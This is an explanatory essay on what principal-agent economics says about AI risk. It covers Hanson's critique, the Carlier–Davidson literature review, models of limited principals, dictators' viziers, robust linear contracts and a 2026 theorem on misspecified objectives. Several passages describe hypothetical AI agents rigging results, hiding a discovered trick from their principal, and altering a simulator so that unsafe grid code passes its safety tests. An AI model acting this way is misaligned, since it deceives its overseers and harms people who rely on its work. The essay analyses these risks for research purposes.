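Much of the verdict depends on papers that Carlier and Davidson looked for and did not find. When LessWrong's moderators featured the review, they praised the research but were concerned that readers had to trust that the search was comprehensive. They asked for a description of the search strategy, like those in systematic reviews, so that others could repeat the steps and spot gaps. Such a description normally covers the databases, the search terms, and the rules for including or rejecting a paper.

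Posting elsewhere on the forum as apc, Carlier wrote that he didn't think his literature review was "totally thorough", although the few economists he had asked could not suggest anything he hadn't seen. He also acknowledged that talking to more economists might have revealed more disagreement about whether models of unawareness are useful.

Other evidence supports the claim that models with a less capable principal are rare. Yamashita said so, and a survey of behavioral contract theory that Carlier and Davidson quote found that researchers almost always assume a fully rational principal. Another reader looked through the five reviews Hanson linked in his post, searched Google Scholar, and found no such model. A more careful search might find ten papers instead of two, which would still be very few. Their results would matter more than their number, and Hanson's position would be much stronger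 if they consistently showed modest rents.

Having no model that shows a danger is different from having a model that shows there is none. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that very capable agents are especially dangerous to less capable principals. Suppose also that a good study would find no extra danger with probability 0.9 if there is none, and with probability 0.1 if there is. If the study finds no extra danger, your estimate should fall to 10%, but if nobody has done the study, it should stay at 50%, even if economists have written many papers about perfectly rational principals.

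Hanson's statement that economists have not found smarter agents to be more problematic could be true because economists looked and found no such pattern, or because hardly anybody has looked. The search suggests that the second explanation is mostly right. Garrett made the same distinction about unawareness when he warned against taking the literature to mean that harmful incentives "cannot happen".

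Hanson argued that the missing models do tell us something. Economists try to explain real agency relations, so if models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real problems, economists would have plenty of room to develop models that include it. The lack of such models is therefore some evidence about the problems people have with human agents today. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems far more capable than their users, because economists have had little reason to model those. Yamashita's explanation that theorists had been asking other questions also makes the lack of models less informative.

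### Reception and later work

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, endorsed the review in July 2020. He had discussed Hanson's critique in a podcast interview, and a reader asked whether he still thought the critique was worth exploring in more detail. Garfinkel answered that there was more thinking to do, but that Carlier and Davidson had done good work since the interview. He was "pretty persuaded" by their conclusion. His opinion carries some weight because he had doubted that Christiano's first scenario would make people worse off. But he had also commented on the review and contributed one of its arguments about enforcement, so he was not an independent referee.

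Other readers wanted to take the work in different directions. One was most excited by the prospect of new models in which the agent is more powerful than the principal. Another thought that research on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimize for it, would better capture the problem of powerful agents and overlooked consequences.

No later systematic review appears to have repeated or overturned the search, although one could exist in an economics journal that few AI researchers read. The topic page on principal-agent problems at the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, lists two posts besides the review, and neither is a survey of the economics. More recent work has tended to apply agency theory to AI. For example, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is a position paper about language-model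 agents that secretly pursue goals of their own.

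## Agents more capable than their principals

The agent in the standard model reasons perfectly, so in one sense economists have studied superhuman agents for decades. Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that if such agents earn only modest rents, it is hard to see why smarter AI systems would bring about an apocalypse. His critics answered that the principal in these models also reasons perfectly, so the agent may know things that the principal doesn't, but it never reasons better. In AI risk scenarios, the agent is ahead in both knowledge and reasoning.

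### The objection from Christiano and Shah

Paul Christiano wrote in a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that he expected models of principals and agents with limited reasoning to show agency costs similar to those caused by private information. He thought most researchers already treat differences in intelligence this way, because much of what they call private information is something the principal could in theory have worked out. For example, an investor could read everything her fund manager reads, but she lacks the time and training.

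Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause agency problems, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. He added that, in human experience, smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents.

A principal who understands the work less well than its agent may be unable to judge the agent's effort even by watching. A client who can't read code, for example, may watch a programmer all day without learning whether she is doing the job properly. In the worked example, the principal keeps 68 if it can observe effort and 64 if it can't, a loss of 4, which is modest, as Hanson expected. If a capability gap only adds to the agent's private information, as Christiano suggested, it need not lead to disaster.

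The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection. He thought the natural way to fit AI alignment into this framework was to make the principal less rational than the agent. He wrote that an AI system could at least conceivably make humans worse off. The standard model cannot represent this, because a rational principal always does at least as well by delegating as by keeping all control.

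Shah is right about the standard model, so its lack of disasters is an assumption, not a finding. But his argument does not show that a principal with limited reasoning would lose much.

In the worked example, an obedient agent works whenever the principal asks, while a calculating agent does whatever benefits it most. The table shows what the principal gains on average if it offers the right contract, makes a small mistake, or makes a large one.

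| Contract | Principal's gain with an obedient agent | Principal's gain with a calculating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 20 (correct) | 64 | 64 |
| Bonus of 19 (small mistake) | 64.8 | 16.2 |
| Flat wage of 30 (large mistake) | 50 | −10 |

With a bonus of 19, the agent gains 0.8 × 19 − 12 = 3.2 by working and 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 by idling. An obedient agent works anyway, but a calculating one notices the difference and idles, which leaves the principal 48.6 worse off than with an obedient agent. For a principal that reasoned perfectly, the gap would be only 4, because it could pay an obedient agent 12 and keep 68, and it would keep 64 with a calculating one.

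With a flat wage of 30, the principal is worse off than if it had hired nobody, an outcome Shah said the standard model rules out. Hanson had asked for concrete models in which relative intelligence creates large agency problems. This model is a very simple example, and its results follow directly from the mistakes it assumes.

The damage in this model is limited, because an agent that can do nothing worse than idle cannot cost the principal more than its pay. A principal that knows it makes mistakes can also protect itself cheaply, so it is in much less danger than one that makes mistakes without realizing it. If it offers a bonus of 25 instead of 20, the agent will work even if effort turns out to cost as much as 15. This safety margin costs the principal 4, leaving it with 60.

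### The search for a limited principal

Hanson told both Christiano and Shah that economists already had some models in which the agent is perfectly rational and the principal is boundedly rational, meaning its reasoning or attention is limited. He said these models don't show huge added rents. If he is right, that result would be a direct answer to the objection.

Readers on LessWrong asked him which models he meant, one of them because the models' conclusions seemed very counterintuitive. Shah, who also asked for references, gave the example of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Shah saw it as the extreme case of a capable agent with a limited principal, and expected it to destroy almost everything of value. He agreed that the case was unlikely and used it only to make the disagreement clear. However, the paperclip system differs from an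 economist's agent in more than intelligence. The economist's agent also has interests of its own, but it will do what the principal wants for a large enough bonus.

Hanson replied to the reader who had found the conclusions counterintuitive by linking to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". When the reader asked again, Hanson suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and listed three papers.

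In *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships*, Erlei ran six versions of a standard hidden-action experiment. The participants' behavior was inconsistent with agency theory in all six. It was much closer to the predictions of a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make errors. In that model, both principals and agents make errors, so neither is more capable than the other.

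*Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013) models an agent who may be unaware of some possible actions. Being unaware of an action means not having it in mind at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. For example, an employee might not know that her employer could provide a poor retirement plan. Chen and Zhao call the principal "omniscient". They note that their analysis could extend to a partly aware principal, but they leave that case out because they are interested in how the agent's sophistication affects the contract.

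Hanson's remaining suggestion was a student thesis. A reader checked all three suggestions and reported that each had either a limited agent with a perfectly rational principal or two equally limited parties.

The roles in Chen and Zhao's paper are the reverse of those in AI risk, but the results are still instructive. If the less aware party takes a contract at face value, the other party can exploit her with an offer that is too good to be true. This becomes impossible if she asks why anyone would make such an offer. It becomes possible again if she thinks the offer might be an honest mistake, and is more likely when traps are rare. Less aware parties can therefore protect themselves by being suspicious, even if they can't tell what is wrong, but a long run of honest dealings makes them less suspicious.

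Alexis Carlier also had trouble finding relevant papers. He suggested "Optimal Delegation and Limited Awareness", apparently an early version of *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*. He considered it relevant if knowing more facts about the world counts as being more capable. Two other papers dealt with limited reasoning but not quite with principals and agents. In some models the principal and agent start from different beliefs, but the false beliefs are typically the agent's.

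He also quoted the survey *Behavioural Contract Theory*, in which a fully rational principal usually faces an agent with some psychological quirk. Auster (2013) similarly pairs a fully aware principal with an unaware agent. The principal can exploit the agent by not mentioning some possible events, but mentioning them in the contract lets it use them as evidence of whether the agent worked. The best contract mentions unlikely events that reveal a lot about effort.

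In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Tom Davidson explain why theorists have rarely modelled principals with limited abilities. Economists often study firms that profit from the mistakes of individual customers or workers, and in those cases the firm is the principal. Yamashita gave the same reason.

One of the two exceptions that Carlier and Davidson found is Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008). In its model, either party may be unaware of some of its own actions or the other's. The principal may also be wrong about what the agent is aware of. After they sign the contract, either may be surprised by what the other does.

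So Hanson was right that economists had modeled a limited principal before 2019. But nobody in the LessWrong discussion produced the model he needed to answer his critics, in which the principal is limited, the agent is not, and rents stay modest. Zhao's model doesn't fill that gap, because a principal who can be surprised lacks the foresight that protects principals in the standard model. It also isn't quite the model Shah wanted, since Zhao's principal doesn't know about certain actions, whereas Shah was asking about a principal who is worse at reasoning.

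### What greater capability changes

"More capable" can mean that an agent does the same work at lower cost, knows more than the principal, or has more actions available. Each of these affects the principal differently.

The principal usually benefits when effort costs the agent less. If effort costs the agent 6 instead of 12, a bonus of 10 is enough to get the agent to work. Expected pay is 8, so the principal keeps 72 instead of 64, and the agent's rent falls from 4 to 2. This fits Hanson's suspicion that a child ruler is better off with a more capable adviser.

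Skill can also make an agent harder to motivate. A brilliant student can often pass an exam without studying, so her grade is weak evidence of how hard she worked. Suppose effort still costs 12 and leads to success with probability 0.8, but the agent is now talented enough to succeed with probability 0.4 without effort. The bonus must rise to 30, and the principal keeps 56. The principal would do better with the less talented agent, though hiring the talented one is still much better than hiring nobody. Hanson could reply that the problem is that results are weak evidence of effort, which he had already listed among the factors that make agency harder.

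An agent's knowledge can cost the principal money even if its effort is visible. Suppose effort costs either 12 or 24, with equal probability. If neither side knows which until the work is done, the principal can pay the average cost of 18 and keep 62. If the agent knows in advance, the principal has to pay 24 to be sure of getting the work done, and keeps 56. Offering 12 would leave the principal with only 44 on average, because the agent would idle whenever its cost was 24. The agent's knowledge therefore costs the principal 6, which is also the agent's average rent.

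As the principal's uncertainty increases, this loss peaks at 12, when the higher cost is 36 instead of 24. Beyond that point, the loss shrinks because the principal does better by offering to pay 12 and accepting that a high-cost agent will idle. The principal can limit its loss this way because it knows the possible costs, but not which one is true.

A more capable agent's lower costs can also outweigh the effect of its private knowledge. Suppose its cost is either 6 or 12 and only the agent knows which. The principal pays 12 and keeps 68, more than the 62 it would get from the less capable agent who didn't know its own cost. This example fits Hanson's view that principals gain overall from better agents.

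A larger action set can help or harm the principal. The agent might discover a cheaper method or a way to profit from sabotage. Sabotage is most dangerous when the principal doesn't foresee it.

AI systems that become more capable are likely to change in all of these ways at once, so Hanson's claim about what happens "all else equal" leaves much about them unsettled. An AI system that writes code faster may also know more about the code than its user does, and may have more ways to make a poor program pass its tests.

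### Dictators and their viziers

Political economists have studied agents whose competence makes them dangerous. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, is about rulers who must choose between loyal ministers and competent ones. A competent vizier, or chief minister, is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots against the ruler will succeed. The political economist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies.

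An example shows how competence can undermine loyalty. Plotters ask a ruler's adviser to join them. If the adviser betrays the ruler, he gains 100 when the plot succeeds and loses 150 when it fails. Half of all plots are strong and succeed with probability 0.9, and the rest are weak and succeed with probability 0.1.

| | Expected gain from joining | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who can't tell plots apart | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25 | stays loyal |
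| Adviser who sees that the plot is strong | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 | joins |
| Adviser who sees that the plot is weak | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 150 = −125 | stays loyal |

Both advisers want the same things and face the same punishment. If plots need the adviser's help, the ruler is safe with the adviser who can't tell plots apart, but falls with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with the perceptive one.

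Suppose the perceptive adviser is also better at his job, so his work is worth 72 to the ruler and the other's is worth 64. If the ruler values keeping the throne at 100, the perceptive adviser is worth only 72 − 45 = 27, and the ruler should choose the less perceptive one. The extra 8 from the perceptive adviser's work justifies the risk only if the ruler values keeping the throne at less than about 18.

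If every available adviser became perceptive, the ruler would still hire one, because an adviser would be worth 27 to him, but he would be 37 worse off than before. If losing the throne would leave him 200 worse off, a perceptive adviser would be worth 72 − 90 = −18, and he would do without one. A smarter pool of agents harms the principal in this example, though Hanson had found it far from obvious that this would happen to the young monarch.

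The ruler here reasons well. He knows the odds, understands what each adviser would do, and can always refuse to hire. But he is vulnerable because the adviser knows which plots are strong and a successful traitor escapes punishment. The penalty for a failed plot would have to rise from 150 to 900 to deter the perceptive adviser from joining a strong one. If a court could punish every betrayal, the adviser's insight would not harm the ruler.

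Other political economists have built on this work. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) is also about why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates. In Zakharov's model, a subordinate repeatedly chooses how loyal to be, and these choices determine the dictator's chance of survival. Gehlbach has been working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup. He calls this a "peculiar feature" for an agency model, although it is close to what people fear from AI.

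*Dictators and Their Viziers* contradicts Hanson if he meant that no agency model makes smarter agents more troublesome. He can't easily dismiss it as belonging to another field, because he told his critics that political scientists, sociologists and lawyers also use the agency literature. But he was probably describing a general pattern. When Stuart Armstrong gave historical examples of betrayal, Hanson answered that a few cases were hardly evidence that smarter agents cause larger problems on average, and he could say the same about a few models of dictatorship.

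The vizier model also cannot show how large the losses would be. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 column in The Moscow Times, Sonin called it a "toy model" and wrote that such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The model shows that competence can make betrayal more attractive, which refutes any universal claim to the contrary, but it cannot predict a catastrophe.

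The model does weaken Hanson's appeal to human experience. If rulers avoid advisers who are clever enough to betray them, few clever advisers will get the chance, and the ones people observe will look harmless. The modest losses observed may therefore reflect the principals' caution. People could also be cautious about AI by using less capable systems, but competition makes this harder, just as a ruler may need clever advisers if a neighboring ruler has them.

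Caution can also do great harm. Egorov and Sonin later developed a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the threat to a dictator but raises the stakes, so he values loyalty more and competence less. They connect this to disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which better-informed subordinates could not stop a terrible decision. The agents in these cases were too weak to prevent harm, and most of the victims were the ruler's subjects.

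### Limited principals in newer work

Researchers have continued to model less capable principals since Carlier and Davidson's review. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Lei and Zhao (2021) study an investor who delegates a choice of projects to a financial expert. The expert is aware of more possible states of the world than she is, and decides beforehand how many to reveal. If she is already aware of many, he reveals the rest. Otherwise he reveals only some or none.

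A less aware investor also tends to let the expert choose from more projects, which gives him more reason to keep her unaware. For example, an investor who has never thought about a currency collapse may see no reason to forbid foreign loans, and an expert who wants to make such loans has no reason to mention the risk. This supports the part of Christiano's story in which people hand over more control as the world becomes harder for them to understand. But the result is about awareness, so we can't use it to estimate how much people would lose by relying on AI systems.

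In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) model a principal that must choose what to observe because attention takes effort. They look for solutions with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They write that comparatively little is known about boundedly rational principals, especially those who deal with several agents over time and have several sources of information. A person who supervises many AI agents at once is in that position.

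In 2026, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* described the advantage of AI agents as informational, much as Christiano had. The paper traces the problem to misaligned goals and the principal's lack of information about what the agent is doing. It also argues that some of the terms AI researchers use for scheming, such as "covert subversion", already have definitions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for people with private information and their own interests.

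The paper applies this framework both to people who delegate to language models and to language models that delegate to one another. Economists usually assume that both parties are equally rational. This assumption fits a language model delegating to a copy of itself better than it fits a person supervising a far more capable system, because the model can reason as well as its copy even if it doesn't know what the copy is doing.

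## Harmful actions the principal does not foresee

In the standard model, the principal knows every action the agent can take. In the AI scenario that goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the agent causes damage while doing its job, through an action the principal did not foresee. Hanson aimed his 2019 critique at Christiano's scenario, but it could apply equally well to this one.

### The accident scenario

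Ben Garfinkel calls this a risk from "accidents". In the scenario he describes, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or any person. Its developers give it a goal meant to capture how they want it to behave, but the goal turns out to be quite simple, and the system pursues it in a way that violates much of what they had in mind. This can happen without the developers intending harm or the system having harm as a goal.

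*Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives an example in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that rapidly restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* describes this in economic terms as a principal who is unaware of a catastrophic action that would serve the agent's goal. The developers may wrongly believe that the system can't take the action, or they may not notice that the action would satisfy the goal they wrote down. A more intelligent agent thinks of more actions, so it is more likely to find one like this. The action is dangerous only if it harms the principal, helps the agent and surprises the principal. An agent has no reason to take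 an action that doesn't help it, and a principal who foresees the action can guard against it.

In nearly all agency models, the principal knows every action the agent can take. Carlier and Davidson therefore conclude that these models "assume, rather than show" that there is no risk from accidents.

### Garrett's remark

Carlier and Davidson asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about a slightly misremembered version of Russell's example, in which the machine's task is to reduce carbon dioxide. Garrett said this would be easy to model. In his model, the principal rewards lower carbon dioxide and thinks capturing and storing it is the only method. She overlooks a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so she "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone." Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to this kind of unawareness because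 the conclusion follows so directly.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has one more possible action, rigging the project, which costs it 2. A rigged project always registers as a success, but it produces nothing of value and does the principal L worth of harm. The principal doesn't know this is possible and offers the usual bonus of 20. The agent gains 20 − 2 = 18 by rigging the project and only 4 by working, so it rigs the project and the principal loses 20 + L. The principal expected to gain 64, but if L is 1,000, it loses 1,020.

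A principal who knew about the rigging still couldn't get the agent to work honestly by paying it. Rigging is easier for the agent than honest work and more likely to earn the bonus, so any bonus large enough to motivate honest work would motivate rigging even more. The principal would do best to pay nothing, let the agent idle and collect 20 on average. Knowing about this one action is therefore worth 1,040 to the principal, even though perfect delegation would earn it at most 68.

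The principal could also inspect the work. Suppose an inspection catches rigging with probability 0.7, and an agent who gets caught receives no bonus. Rigging then earns the agent 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4, no more than honest work. The inspection would be worth up to 64 − 20 = 44 to the principal, but the inspector would have to know what to look for.

### Would better models help?

Carlier and Davidson doubted that more elaborate models of this kind would be worth building. Once a modeler assumes the agent has a harmful action that the principal doesn't know about, the result follows almost automatically. They describe a published model, apparently Zhao's, in which a worker can improve his short-run performance in a way that reduces his employer's future benefit. Unsurprisingly, the worker is better off if he knows about this trick, and the employer is worse off when he uses it. The worked example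 has the same weakness, since 1,000 of the 1,020 loss was assumed.

They also argued that such models can't resolve the main uncertainty, which is whether developers will overlook a catastrophic action. People disagree about this, and anyone building a model has to assume an answer. Carlier and Davidson give the example of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who believes that designers can rule out harmful behavior by adding a few simple terms to a system's goal. If he built a superintelligent system this way, an agency model wouldn't show whether his terms covered every danger. Since nobody knows what such a system might think of doing, any list of its actions would also be highly speculative.

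Hanson found this unconvincing. He pointed out that unawareness is common in ordinary agency relations. Employers, for example, are often surprised by what their employees do. He thought people who worry about AI could either claim that unawareness of AI systems' actions differs greatly in type or scale from the ordinary kind, or accept that models of unawareness would be a real contribution to economics. In the second case, he thought they had a mild burden to produce some.

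Carlier answered that the economists he had spoken to thought such models were too obvious to be very informative. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow fairly directly from the assumptions, and that simple models can still be useful.

One of the review's two writers accepted Hanson's first option. He agreed that the accident scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from human cases, and that this lack of precedent counts against it. But he thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally produce that difference. Agency theory does not help predict whether such a gap will appear.

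Hanson's comparison with supply and demand is fair. Most people know without a model that a tax raises prices, but the model also shows that the size of the increase depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. A model of unforeseen actions could be useful in the same way if it showed how much a suspicious principal should change its behavior, or what it can do to protect itself.

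### A principal who suspects something

In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson suggest it may be more realistic to assume that the principal knows there is some chance of a catastrophic surprise but doesn't know what the surprise would be.

Suppose the principal thinks there is a probability q that the agent has some way of rigging the project. If it offers the bonus of 20, it gets 64 when rigging is impossible and loses 20 + L when it is possible. If it pays nothing, the agent has no reason to rig anything, and the principal gets 20 either way. The bonus is therefore at least as good as no pay only if

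64(1 − q) − (20 + L)q ≥ 20

which simplifies to q ≤ 44/(84 + L).

| Harm from rigging (L) | Highest probability of rigging at which the bonus is worth offering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

When the harm is large, making it ten times larger cuts the acceptable probability to about a tenth of what it was. The principal can therefore have reason to give up on incentives without believing that a disaster is likely. But the rule requires estimates of q and L, and both are hard to estimate for a principal who can't say what the action would be.

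Under this rule, the principal accepts more risk when other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose rigging does 1,000 worth of damage, but only 100 of it falls on the principal. The principal will offer the bonus as long as q is below 24%. If it counted everyone's losses, the limit would be 4%. When q is between 4% and 24%, a principal who reasons correctly will offer a bonus that leaves people as a whole worse off on average.

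Competition makes the principal more willing to take risks. Suppose a rival is already using such agents, and a principal who holds back ends up with −100 instead of 20. Even if the principal bears all 1,000 of the damage, the highest probability of damage it will accept rises from 4% to 15%. Carlier and Davidson left this kind of case to public economics.

### Models of unawareness

Economists who study unawareness mostly look at cases where the agent, rather than the principal, is unaware of something. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, von Thadden and Zhao (2012) consider an employee who works out of habit and doesn't realize that she could choose how hard to work. Her employer can write a contract that explains the choice and rewards effort, or one that doesn't mention it.

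Explaining the choice to the worker lets the employer steer her effort, but he then has to give her a reason not to slack off. He therefore keeps quiet if her habits are close enough to what he wants. He tells her if she is far too lazy. He also tells her if she is far too diligent, because he would otherwise have to compensate her for effort that does him little good.

Something similar happens in the worked example if the agent works out of habit and has never thought of idling. A bonus of 15 is enough, since 0.8 × 15 covers the agent's cost of 12, and the principal keeps 68 instead of 64. But an agent who knows about idling would accept this bonus and idle, leaving the principal with 17. If the principal can't tell the two kinds of agent apart, the lower bonus is better for the principal only if fewer than about 8% of agents know they can idle.

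Von Thadden and Zhao find this pattern in their more general model. When few agents are aware of the choice, the principal offers contracts that keep the others unaware, but the principal can do better by explaining it to everyone once many agents know. They suggest that the financial industry may have made this shift around 1990, when it moved toward performance pay.

In other models, one party is unaware of possible events rather than possible actions. As von Thadden and Zhao describe it, Filiz-Ozbay's 2008 model has a rational insurer and a customer who is unaware of some possible events. For example, a homeowner who has never thought about floods won't notice that her policy doesn't cover them. Filiz-Ozbay also argued that a satisfactory theory should allow the less aware party to wonder why the contract has the terms it does. In Auster's model, too, the better-informed party decides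 which unlikely events to mention.

An AI agent would itself decide what to tell the principal. In the worked example, an agent that has found a way to rig the project gains 18 by keeping quiet. If it told the principal, the principal would stop offering a bonus, and the agent would get nothing.

A principal that suspects the agent can rig the result could pay it to say so. Suppose the contract pays 20 for success or 20 for reporting a way to rig the result, but not both. Rigging can't bring the agent more than the bonus, so an agent that has found a trick does better by reporting it. The principal then pays 20 for the report, lets the agent idle and breaks even. If there is no trick, the agent works and the principal gets 64. However large L is, this contract is better for the principal than paying nothing as long as q is below 69%. With the ordinary bonus, the limit was 4% when L was 1,000.

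This supports Hanson's view that simple models can be useful. The principal doesn't have to know what the trick is, what it costs the agent or how much harm it would do, but does have to recognize a real trick when the agent describes it. If a much more capable agent could pass off an invented trick as real, every agent would collect 20 without doing any work. The scheme also requires an agent that wants the payment more than whatever else rigging would achieve.

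### Sharing output with an unpredictable agent

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows how sharing output can protect a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions. The principal doesn't know what the others are or how likely they are, so it judges each contract by the worst average result that any of them could produce. As in the worked example, both sides are risk-neutral and the agent's pay can't fall below zero.

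Let α be the agent's share of output, and suppose that working is the best of the actions the principal knows the agent can take. The proof has three steps.

1. The agent can always work, which produces 80 on average and costs 12, so it can be sure of gaining 80α − 12. It will choose an unknown action only if that action gives it at least as much.
2. No action costs the agent less than zero, so its average pay can't be lower than its gain. Its pay is therefore at least 80α − 12, whatever it does.
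3. For every unit the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. The principal therefore gets at least (1 − α)/α × (80α − 12).

This guarantee is highest when α is √(12/80), or about 0.39. The guarantee is then (√80 − √12)², or about 30. The table compares several shares. Since success is worth 100, the bonus of 20 is the same as a share of 0.2.

| Agent's share of output | Principal's gain if there are no unknown actions | Principal's guaranteed gain |
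|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 28 |
| 0.39 | 49 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 28 |

The bonus of 20 is the best contract for a principal who knows the whole action set, but it guarantees the principal less than paying nothing would. Raising the share to 0.39 lowers the principal's payoff by 15 in the case it expects, but makes its worst case much better. The worst unknown action under this contract is a shortcut that costs the agent nothing and succeeds slightly less than half the time. It gives the agent about 19, the same as honest work, and leaves the principal with 30.

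Carroll's main result is that no contract offers the principal a better guarantee than the best linear contract. The principal knows almost nothing about what the agent will do, except that the agent won't accept less than it could get from a known action. That knowledge protects the principal only if the principal does well whenever the agent does. A contract that paid a large bonus for a middling result and nothing for the best one would break that connection. For any nonlinear contract, Carroll constructs a linear one that never pays the agent less and guarantees the principal at least as much. The result holds even if the principal allows for only one unknown action, provided that action could be almost anything.

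Carroll left open what happens if the principal chooses its contract at random. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that linear contracts are still best in that case, and that the gain from randomizing can be arbitrarily large.

Carroll's principal knows that it may be missing something, so it isn't unaware in the strict sense. But his result weakens Carlier and Davidson's case against new models, because the conclusion is far from immediate and doesn't require anyone to guess what the unknown actions are. It also shows that a surprising action isn't enough to cause a disaster, since under Carroll's assumptions the agent can do something the principal never imagined and still leave the principal better off.

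### When the guarantee fails

Rigging breaks the third step of the proof. At a share of 0.39, a recorded success pays the agent about 39, so it gains 37 by rigging the project and only 19 by working. The principal's remaining 61 is recorded but never produced, so the principal loses 39 + L, which is more than it loses under the original bonus. Raising the agent's share protects the principal from shortcuts that produce less, but it makes faking success more profitable.

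The guarantee also depends on how bad the worst result can be. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero and notes that this is only a matter of where the scale starts, because the principal can instead pay a share of any output above the lowest level. But a different lowest level still changes the size of the guarantee a good deal.

Suppose an unknown action could cause a loss of up to 28, which the principal's records would show. To give the agent a reason to avoid that action, the principal now has to pay something even when the project fails without causing such a loss. Under the best output-sharing contract, the principal pays the agent about 9 after an ordinary failure, 43 after a success and nothing after the worst loss. This guarantees the principal only 20, which it could have had by paying nothing. If the possible loss is any larger, no contract guarantees more than 20.

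The principal would be much safer if the agent could pay for the damage. Carroll points out that without limited liability, the principal could sell the project to the agent, who would then bear any later loss. But no agent could cover the cost of a disaster that derailed civilization, and the sale wouldn't protect anyone else harmed.

Finally, the agent might want to take a harmful action for its own sake. Carroll's model can allow for this if the private benefit, which is what the action is worth to the agent apart from any pay, is small. If an unknown action could have a private benefit of up to 10, the guarantee in the worked example drops from 30 to 18. If the benefit could be 68 or more, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll says the model is unsuitable where private benefits could be very large, such as when an agent might steal all the output.

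Accident scenarios tend to violate several of these conditions together. The machine that saves the oceans scores well on the measure its users chose, does more damage than anyone could pay for, and may give more weight to the water's chemistry than to any reward. Carroll's result therefore offers little reassurance about such a machine. It is more relevant to an AI system whose output people can measure accurately and whose worst mistakes someone could pay for.

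### A theorem about misspecified objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to derive an assumption of Garrett's model, that the designer will overlook a disastrous possibility. Their model has no wages or contracts. A designer gives an AI system a reward function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome. The system knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

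The scores only approximate what the designer wants. They are "consequentialist" in the sense that they depend only on the outcome, not on how the system achieved it. The designer must set them before the system learns about its environment and can't revise them later.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold that lies between two values, each based on a different kind of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The contemporary value is the best average result from behavior of this kind. A superintelligent robot that pursued a randomly chosen goal would be much more dangerous, because it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The primordial value is the best average result from pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes.

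Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the reward function must contain if the system is to stay above the threshold. In bits, this minimum is

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

T is the threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. In the cases of concern, b is close to zero. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the system might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

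One way to understand the formula is to picture the designer writing a list of safe outcomes. If safe outcomes are rare, identifying even one takes a lot of information, which is reflected in the bracketed part of the formula. The system may be unable to bring about the first outcome on the list, or the second, so the designer needs to list about 1/p outcomes to be reasonably sure that one of them is possible.

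Suppose T is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million. The part in brackets is about 4 bits, so the reward function needs at least 4 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte, which would be easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic figures are far higher. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

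They illustrate the danger with a system that manages the code for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The system loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could add a rule against either trick after learning of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

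The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. In this version, p measures how attainable a group is. They argue that grouping may not help much, because if all the outcomes in a group are attainable under the same conditions, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them.

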